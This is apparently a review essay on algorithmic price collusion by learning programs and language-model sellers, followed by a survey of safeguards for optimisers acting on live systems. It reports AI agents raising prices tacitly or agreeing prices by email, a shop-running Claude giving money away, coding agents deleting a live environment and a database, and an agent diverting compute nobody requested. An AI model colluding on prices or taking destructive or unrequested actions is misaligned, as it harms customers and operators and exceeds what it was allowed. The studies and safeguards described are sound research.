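Pricing algorithms can fail when their experiments are synchronised. Suppose both sellers in the table above always happen to try the same price in the same round. Each earns $22.30 when both charge $1.473 and $33.75 when both charge $1.925, so each concludes that the higher price is better. Neither discovers that it could earn $41.17 by undercutting the other.

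This may explain a result in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), which paired seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in every combination in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without an upper-confidence-bound learner ended near the competitive price. Two upper-confidence-bound sellers stayed close to the price ceiling. That method involves no randomness, so two copies can easily move together.

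Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied algorithms that updated their estimate for every price in each round, calculating what the prices they had not charged would have earned. Prices then typically fell to the competitive level. This suggests that Q-learners keep prices high because they learn about one price at a time.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the critics' one-price-at-a-time algorithms explored mechanically, whereas their own explored at random. They maintain that such algorithms learn genuine collusion when they explore at random. The forced price cut supports their view for Q-learning in this market, because a seller that had merely failed to learn would not make undercutting unprofitable. It doesn't follow that other algorithms with high prices are colluding.

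### A million rounds of practice

Q-learners need about a million rounds to settle, which would take 114 years at one price change an hour. They would also have to charge random prices for much of that time, and a competitor could exploit them while they learned, so it is unclear why a firm would choose them.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested whether soft actor-critic, a more modern method, is faster. It replaces the table with neural networks, so each round updates the program's estimates for all similar prices at once, and it explores most where those estimates are poor. Frick ran 100 simulations of the two-seller market for 50,000 rounds each, or about six years of hourly prices.

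The average profit gain was about 0.3, with a range from 0.1 to 0.6. This is weak evidence by itself, because the programs could only choose prices between just below the competitive level and just above the monopoly level, so even sellers who picked at random would score well above zero.

The forced price cut is a more informative test. In 36% of tests, cutting the price for one round was unprofitable, and in those cases the rival typically punished the cut for one round and then let prices rise again. When the cut was profitable, the gain was typically on the order of hundredths of a percent, so a seller would have had little reason to make it. But 41% of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level. Undercutting is unprofitable at competitive prices anyway, so an unprofitable cut indicates collusion only if prices are also high.

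Frick thus cuts the learning time by a factor of 20, but only some runs produce collusion, and six years is still a long time for a shop. The outcome also still depends heavily on the choice of algorithm. Frick mentions that another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 0.8 in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, however, the same method moved towards the competitive price.

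### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without practice rounds because it is already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each of the two sellers. Each round, the model received the prices and results from the last 100 rounds and its own plans from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

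Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, testing each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. The first told the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but profits came close to the monopoly level under the first prompt. A business owner could easily write either instruction without thinking about competitors.

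With the first prompt, the model also wrote more about its concerns over price wars. To test whether such text affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier round of the runs, replaced the model's plans with text about avoiding a price war, and had it choose prices again. The new prices were substantially higher. The researchers report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

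The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second, and in few runs did they come near the monopoly level.

The outcome also depends on how the seller connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in the market where the seller with the lower price gets every customer. In the first, the model received the raw price history and set a price each round, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. Two sellers using this set-up kept prices high. In the second, the model received a summary of its results every 25 rounds and assigned a probability to each possible price, and software used those probabilities to draw the next 25 prices. Two sellers using this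 set-up moved towards the competitive price. The second set-up is also cheaper to run because it calls the model less often.

### Markets with different kinds of seller

Competing sellers will rarely run identical software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced one difference between sellers at a time, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told a "patient" seller to maximise long-term profit and a "short-sighted" one to maximise short-term profit.

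| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| One patient with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
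| Five patient | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing algorithm types disrupts collusion entirely, because a Q-learner cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal a high price. But the runs lasted 1,000 rounds, too few for a Q-learner that was still learning to learn much. Prices were also slightly higher with the Q-learner in the market than between two language models with unequal data.

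When two versions of one model differed in size, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed, so the difference did not help customers.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixes models from four companies in a market of four sellers, where the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. Lee used the cheapest current version of each model, with as little reasoning as its provider allowed. Each of 11 mixes ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for eight of the mixes. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

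| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

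The GPT sellers had the lowest profit gain and the highest price. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, so they lost customers and the remaining customers overpaid. In 4 of the 20 Gemini runs, all sellers stayed at their opening price of $3.00, which the models described as stable cooperation even though each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive overall than uniform ones. Their average profit gain was 0.31, compared with 0.40 in uniform markets. Adding Gemini tended to raise the profit gain and adding Claude tended to lower it, but none of these effects remains significant after correcting for the seven mixes tested. The evidence for differences between uniform markets is much stronger.

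Gemini set the highest opening price and kept its prices high, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when it shared a market with them, because they charged a few cents less and took its customers. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. Sellers that respond to undercutting so rarely are doing little to enforce a cartel, even if their prices are high.

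### Is anyone punishing the undercutter?

To test this, Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and compare the rival's next moves in the copy and the original. Both versions use the same random numbers as far as the software allows, so any difference should come from the cut.

Tran and Yu first trained a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different opponents. The model learned to keep its price high against an opponent that always copied its last price, and to match price cuts against one that often undercut it. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about $2 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an observer could not tell them apart by their prices and profits.

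A seller forced to cut its price from $2 to $1.80 earns $42.13 in that round instead of $33.33. In the first pair, the other seller never reacted, so undercutting was profitable. In the second, the other seller matched the cut, and the undercutter, now back at $2, earned only $23.67 in the next round. But matching only weakly deters undercutting, because two sellers that copy each other's last price could take turns charging $1.80 indefinitely and average $32.90, slightly below their original profit. Of nine models trained this way, four made a 10% cut unprofitable.

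Among language models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them almost exactly, but reached cartel-like prices in 2 of 8 sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. This result is weaker than the one Fish and colleagues report for the same model, perhaps because Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter. Several models wrote about price wars but did not start any.

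Fish and colleagues also inferred punishment from recorded prices, because a seller's price tended to follow its rival's price from the previous round. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model instructed to consider only the current round, which had no reason to punish. The experiments by Fish and colleagues still show that language models charge high prices, but they are weaker evidence of why.

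The remedy depends on why prices stay high. If the algorithms keep them high by punishing price cuts, a regulator can try to weaken that punishment, for instance by limiting how quickly sellers see each other's prices. If prices are high because the algorithms' models of the market are wrong, a seller with a better algorithm could undercut the others and keep the profit.

### Attempts to bring prices down

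Garra tested three remedies on the DeepSeek sellers, with seven runs for each combination of prompt and remedy. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from each seller's profit. The deduction grew with the seller's accumulated overcharge and with the chance of detection, which rose with the market price. The sellers saw only their reduced profit. The third remedy added a seller that set its prices at random around the competitive level.

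The scores below measure prices instead of profits, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price.

| Remedy | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but regulators cannot add a competitor to a real market whenever they want. Damages are more practical, although a real regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which was known exactly in the simulation.

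Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied language models that chose quantities of two or more products and tended to divide the market between them. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it over 90 runs. A public set of rules, with software that monitored the market and imposed the listed penalties, cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions may therefore help with some models, but penalties that reduce the seller's profit have worked better so far.

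### Agents that can send messages

The sellers described so far could communicate only through their prices. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, several language models run rival simulated vending-machine businesses and can email one another. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to make as much money as it could, had proposed common prices to its competitors, which agreed and raised their prices.

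This was the kind of explicit agreement that would be illegal between companies. As an anecdote from a benchmark, it does not show how often models make such agreements or whether they would keep to them. Tran and Yu ran a small controlled comparison in a simulated financial market. When traders run by Qwen3-8B could send one message per round, they proposed acting together in 79–84% of their messages. No trader threatened to punish a defector, and none reacted when another defected.

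### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), the best-known field study, examines German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. According to Frick's summary, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted such software, while a station that adopted it alone saw no significant change. In markets with two stations, margins rose only after both had adopted. This comparison helps rule out lower costs or better demand prediction as explanations on their own, because either should have benefited a lone adopter too.

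The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how a station set prices, such as more frequent changes or faster reactions to a rival. Random mistakes in this classification would make the measured effect too small. A more serious problem would arise if something else, such as new management or the end of a local price war, changed both the pricing pattern and the margin. Assad and colleagues partly addressed this by using brand-wide adoption decisions, which depend less on conditions at one station.

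Margins took a couple of years to rise, which is far too fast for a Q-learner starting from scratch and setting prices hourly. Frick notes that human managers in another petrol market took about as long to learn to coordinate. The stations' software may have used a faster method, prior data, or hand-written rules for following competitors. The study therefore supports the claim that widespread pricing software can raise prices, but it cannot show whether the programs learned to punish.

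Automated pricing is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that markups later grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Firms choose whether to adopt it, so the faster growth may partly reflect other differences between the firms that do and those that don't.

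### What competition law can reach

American law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but it does not forbid high prices or responding to a rival's prices. If two companies separately buy software that learns to keep prices high, prosecutors may find no agreement, no communication between them and nobody who intended the result. The experiments show that software can learn to do this even when it is instructed only to maximise long-run profit.

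Cases have therefore focused on software that competitors share. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for pooling competing landlords' confidential data. In a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage accepted limits on how it uses such data, without admitting wrongdoing. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case, although the sellers in their study saw only past prices, not confidential records.

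Using the same pricing software as a competitor is not illegal by itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests accused hotels on the Las Vegas Strip of inflating room prices by using the same pricing program. A federal appeals court ruled against the guests in August 2025. Each hotel had bought the program independently and could reject its recommendations, and the guests did not claim that it passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

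Some states have since gone further. New York banned software that coordinates rents among landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 covers any pricing algorithm that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring another business to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start. But separate programs that learn on their own to set high prices involve neither an agreement nor pressure.

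Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official who said in 2026 that a company cannot claim a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there knows how its pricing technology works. A company could test its own program by running Tran and Yu's forced price cut in a simulated market. To run the same test, an outside authority would need a copy of the program and a good model of the market, and it would still have to decide which seller to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, penalising the seller that kept prices high would often have meant penalising Gemini, while Claude and DeepSeek made more of the profit.

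## Limiting what an optimiser can do to a live system

An operator can reset a simulator after a policy does damage, but cannot undo damage to a live system. Much of that damage is side effects, which are changes the optimiser causes in things its objective does not measure. An autoscaler that removes a replica to save $2 an hour can destroy a customer's unsaved work, and a price test can drive away a customer who would have stayed for years.

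An autoscaler can take only a few actions, so its operator can list most of what might go wrong. An agent built on a general-purpose language model may also send messages, grant refunds and delete files, so nobody can list everything it might affect.

### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, did the physical work. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over a workplace chat.

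Claude had instructions to make a profit, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, handed out discount codes to people who asked, and gave some items away. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claude announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it grant requests too readily.

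Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the project's second phase, which used newer models with better tools. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost, and Claude had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required checks among its most effective changes, but it changed many things at once, and employees were also growing tired of asking for deals.

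Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with the power to approve or refuse financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and unlike discounts, these gave up all the revenue from a sale. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

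Restricting discounts left other ways to give money away, which a single cap on the total of discounts, refunds and credits would have covered. The omitted-features theorem describes a similar problem, in which an optimiser sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. Other risks were harder to foresee. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 American law forbids, until an employee intervened. The reported tools for buying stock gave Claude no access to a payment system in either phase. In the second phase, Anthropic withheld that access deliberately so that a person would check every purchase.

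### The Amazon coding agent

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at AWS. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, the Financial Times's sources said that in December 2025 engineers had let a coding agent called Kiro change a system used by customers. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

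Amazon blamed user error. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions), and that the same problem could have occurred with any tool or with manual changes. The interruption affected one region and one service, which shows customers their cloud spending. Amazon called it brief but didn't give a duration, and said the claim of a second AWS incident was entirely false.

Both explanations of the December incident may be partly right, because an agent can delete a live environment only if its permissions allow it. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whether the agent or the engineer was at fault. Amazon has since required a second engineer to review access to production systems.

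Review works only if the reviewer has correct information. In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said one incident involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It said AI-written code caused none of the outages. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting.

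Nolan's main example is an incident in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev's coding agent deleted a live website's database after a set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. Allowing the agent to create resources but not delete them would have prevented the deletion, though some cleaning up would then have had to be done by hand. Developers have also reported that an agent in training diverted compute to a use nobody had requested.

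### Bounds and rate limits

Fixed bounds, such as the maximum price that the two booksellers lacked, block absurd decisions. A minimum price equal to cost would have stopped Claude from selling metal cubes at a loss. Suppose the invented GPU service runs eight replicas to handle 60 requests a second, and its operator allows between 4 and 20 replicas. If a fault makes the autoscaler try to start 80, it wastes at most $24 an hour. But a fault could still cut the service to four replicas, which can answer only 40 requests a second, so the lower bound does not prevent an overload.

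A rate limit gives people time to react. If the autoscaler can remove only one replica every five minutes, a false reading takes at least five minutes to cut the service from eight replicas to six, where the queue begins to grow. A similar limit on adding replicas can do harm. If load jumps to 180 requests a second and the service can add only one replica a minute, about 33,000 requests queue up before capacity matches the load, even if replicas start instantly. Kubernetes therefore lets services grow quickly and shrink slowly.

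Operators can also restrict which decisions the optimiser makes. Vulcan, for example, lets a language model write only a scoring function. Such limits are common in production, but they cannot detect a bad decision within the permitted range.

### Shadow running and gradual rollout

In shadow running, a new policy receives live telemetry and records the actions it would take while the old policy stays in control. Google's dry runs of Autopilot worked this way, and AWARE's learner trained on records from the Kubernetes rules before it took over. A shadow run can reveal crashes, absurd outputs and violated limits without risk to users.

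The records cannot show how the system would have responded to the new policy. If the new policy would have used seven replicas while ten were running, the records contain the latency with ten but not with seven. In pricing, they show what the new policy would have charged but not who would have bought at that price.

A gradual rollout fills part of that gap by giving the policy control over a small share of traffic. Suppose the GPU service sends 1% of its 216,000 hourly requests to a new policy that causes one request in 100,000 to fail. A full day's trial has about a 60% chance of showing no failures, even though a full rollout would cause about two an hour.

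Small trials also miss effects that appear only at scale. One service can usually find a few spare GPUs, but a policy that makes every service request them at once may exhaust the supply. Similarly, a price change for 1% of customers may not provoke a response from rivals. The trial may also end before customers who plan to leave have done so.

### Rollback and fallback

Automatic rollback restores the previous policy when a monitored measurement gets worse. It suits faults that appear quickly and leave no lasting damage. It cannot bring back a deleted database or a lost customer, and it does not end a retry storm that continues after its cause has gone.

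The rollback trigger has to distinguish harm from noise. If a check each minute has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a healthy policy has a 45% chance of being rolled back within an hour. Requiring two bad readings in a row cuts that chance to about 0.6%, but real harm then lasts a minute longer.

A fallback is a simpler controller that takes over when the main one is unreliable. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Joint SLA Admission and Risk Allocation for Cloud Resource Provisioning*, tested one in simulation. Their main controller reserves processor time and memory, aiming to have enough of both in 95% of hours. It decides how to divide the permitted 5% risk of a shortage between the two, but only if past forecast errors provide enough evidence. Otherwise, a fallback takes over and reserves either a fixed amount of capacity or the last hour's demand plus a buffer.

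With 192 hours of past errors, the evidence was sufficient in 86 of 100 simulated cases. Shortages occurred in 4.8% of hours, compared with 5.8% when always using the fallback, but the combined cost of shortages and idle capacity was about 4% higher. With only 48 hours of data, the controller always used the fallback. This cost less than skipping the evidence checks but raised the share of hours with shortages by 4.55 percentage points, so a fallback is not necessarily safer for users.

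Slow execution reduced the main controller's advantage over the fallback. With 384 hours of data, its share of hours with shortages was 0.64 percentage points lower. After Xu and colleagues added a three-hour delay, a six-hour cooldown and capacity steps of 5%, the difference fell to 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the controller still cost more than the fallback.

They also tested a sudden rise in demand of 15% for processor time and 25% for memory, with the same execution limits:

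| Controller | Hours with a shortage | Total cost, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | 62.7% | 0.27 |
| Fallback chosen before the rise | 72.3% | 0.31 |
| Margin updated after every hour | 7.9% | 0.28 |
| Last hour's demand plus a buffer | 6.6% | 0.38 |

The main controller and the fallback, which provided a fixed amount of capacity, both failed in this test because they relied on old data. A rule that followed recent demand coped much better but cost about 40% more than the main controller. Five test periods of recorded demand from a real data centre were too few to show whether the main controller reduced shortages.

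### Two levels of checks in Google's cooling system

Google and DeepMind combined several of these safeguards in a system that cools data centres. An earlier version only made recommendations, which human operators carried out, but the 2018 version controlled the cooling directly in multiple data centres (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

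Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions whose effects it cannot predict confidently and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. It sends its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

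The second check can catch an unsafe command even if the cloud software is faulty. It is more independent than Project Vend's chief executive, which used the same model as the agent it supervised. But a harm that neither set of limits covers can pass both checks. Google also monitors the system continuously and can return control smoothly to conventional rules, and operators can override the system at any time.

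Gamble and Gao report that Google's system initially used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had historically, and about 30% less nine months later. Google made this before-and-after comparison itself, without a control group. It kept the system within a narrow operating range for safety and accepted smaller savings, but did not say how much smaller.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to two large facilities with Trane, which provides building-management systems. Their controller had 59 limits on its actions, such as permitted equipment settings, and could enforce all of them exactly. Another 24 limits applied to future sensor readings, so the controller could only predict whether an action would respect them. It kept an action if

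μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the predicted reading, σ the uncertainty, α the degree of caution and u the limit. In an invented case, a water temperature must stay below 8 °C and α is 2. A prediction of 7.6 °C with an uncertainty of 0.3 fails the test, because 7.6 + 0.6 = 8.2. The building's own system then checked each chosen action and could change it.

A cautious test still depends on a model that can predict the effects of the controller's actions. Early models fitted past data well but did not respond to the actions, because the old rules had made nearly the same choices every time. Such models cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. To make the model respond to actions, Luo and colleagues wrote tests of known physical effects and selected the model's inputs. They also trained it only on data from periods when the new controller was running.

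Too many limits also caused problems. Sometimes they left no permitted action or forbade actions that the conventional controller took routinely. The team had to work with building managers to find the conflicts, and then relax some limits.

In three-month trials, the learned controller used 9% less energy than Trane's conventional rules in one facility and 13% less in the other. Operators cannot assign 1% of a cooling plant's work to a new policy, so the two controllers ran on alternate days. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and load. Both controllers sometimes let sensor readings go outside their limits, at comparable rates.

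Reviewers disagree about whether Google's system is reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it is, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source showing that the controller uses reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to Google's. Under their broader definition, Google's data centres are a counterexample to the claim that operators avoid reinforcement learning in production.

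### Multipliers on violated limits

Formal methods build the limit into the search. One of them, constrained optimisation with a multiplier, puts a price on the limit. To minimise a cost J while keeping a quantity g at or below a limit, the optimiser minimises

J + λ × (g − limit).

The multiplier λ is the adjustable weight described earlier for latency targets. It rises while the limit is broken and falls otherwise, so the operator does not have to choose a fixed penalty, which Luo and colleagues found very hard to set for cooling.

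However, the multiplier λ rises only after a violation. In the earlier example, a penalty of $0.0001 per late request was too low to stop the optimiser from removing a replica, which made 10,000 more requests late each hour. Suppose the service was exactly at its limit before that, and λ starts at $0.0001. If λ rises each hour by $0.001 times the excess share of late requests, here 4.6%, it takes three hours to pass $0.0002, the penalty above which keeping the replica is worthwhile. By then, removing the replica has made 30,000 more requests late.

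If a shortage of GPUs caused the same violation for ten hours, λ would rise by about $0.00046. Afterwards it could fall by at most $0.00001 an hour, even with no late requests, so the service could keep overspending for about 46 hours. A cap on λ would shorten this period but weaken enforcement.

The method's guarantees hold only if some choice meets the limit and conditions stay steady while λ adjusts. Ethereum's base fee acts much like a multiplier on average block size, and Ethereum also has a hard cap on the size of each block. An operator who cannot tolerate temporary violations needs a hard bound as well as a multiplier.

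### Searching only among safe settings

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation may try a setting that breaks a limit. Safe Bayesian optimisation starts from a setting known to be safe and tries another only if a surrogate model predicts, with a margin for uncertainty, that the new setting will stay within the limit. The cooling controller applied the same test to future sensor readings. Each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar settings, so the range of permitted settings can grow.

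As a simplified example, suppose latency must stay at or below 200 milliseconds, the current setting gives 150, and each step away from it can change latency by at most 20. The search may move two steps but not three, because three could raise latency to 210. If it measures 160 milliseconds after two steps, it may move another two, which extends the range of settings it can try.

The guarantee depends on knowing how sharply results can change and how noisy the measurements are. It fails if results change more abruptly than expected, as when a job runs with a 9 GB memory limit but is killed at 7 GB. The search can also miss a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region, and it uses some of its trials to find the boundary.

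A related approach has worked on real equipment. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller for fans and water flow that learned a model of a large commercial data centre through random but safe exploration. The controller used predictive control instead of Bayesian optimisation, so it is stronger evidence for safe exploration in general than for the Bayesian method. Google's Vizier, which is in production, keeps early trials near previous ones, but a nearby trial can still be unsafe.

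### Quantilisation

A quantiliser starts with a distribution of choices that the operator trusts, such as decisions by experienced engineers. It ranks these choices by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. Each choice is then at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If no choice has negative harm, expected harm is also at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times for q = 0.01.

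The earlier case of 10,000 scheduling programs, ten of which a faulty evaluator scores far too high, shows the advantage. Suppose each of the ten would also cause $10,000 of damage:

| Method of choice | Chance of a mismeasured program | Expected damage | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program at random | 0.1% | $10 | 0% |
| Random choice from the best 1% | 10% | $1,000 | about 12% |
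| Highest score | 100% | $10,000 | 0% |

The quantiliser gets most of the gain available from the good programs and reaches its harm limit exactly. That limit may still be too high, because a hundred times the original risk is acceptable only if that risk was small enough. The proof also does not cover harm that the trusted distribution already causes often.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 makes each choice separately, the sequence can become a million times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. An autoscaler that acts every 15 seconds makes 5,760 decisions a day. A quantiliser also cannot choose anything outside the trusted distribution, which rules out the unfamiliar solutions that make program search attractive.

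The main support for quantilisation is the proof. Autopilot, HeteroScale and Meta's autoscaler each calculate a preferred setting instead of sampling from a trusted distribution. Quantilisation remains theoretical for compute allocation and pricing.

### Penalties for side effects

A side-effect penalty discourages changes even when the operator has not listed them as harmful. The optimiser minimises

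J + β × D,

where D measures how far the world moves from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the optimiser had done nothing, and β sets how much that matters.

The baseline and the measure of change are difficult to choose. If the baseline is the system's past state, an autoscaler is penalised for shrinking a service after demand falls, which is its job. If the baseline is inaction, preventing an outage also counts as a change, because the outage would otherwise have happened. Measuring only harmful changes would avoid this, but the operator would have to know which changes are harmful.

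The penalty's weight creates another trade-off. If removing a replica saves $2 and the penalty for that change is $3, the optimiser leaves the replica running even if nobody needs it. With a penalty of $1, it removes the replica even if a customer it doesn't measure loses work worth $100. A useful penalty must distinguish between these cases, so it can't just count changes.

Researchers have tested general side-effect penalties mostly in small simulated worlds, where they can define the state and the baseline exactly. Production systems use narrower versions, such as Autopilot's penalty for changing a task's limit. This penalty reduces one known side effect, which is that tasks get moved between machines, but it does not measure the effect on people who depend on those tasks.
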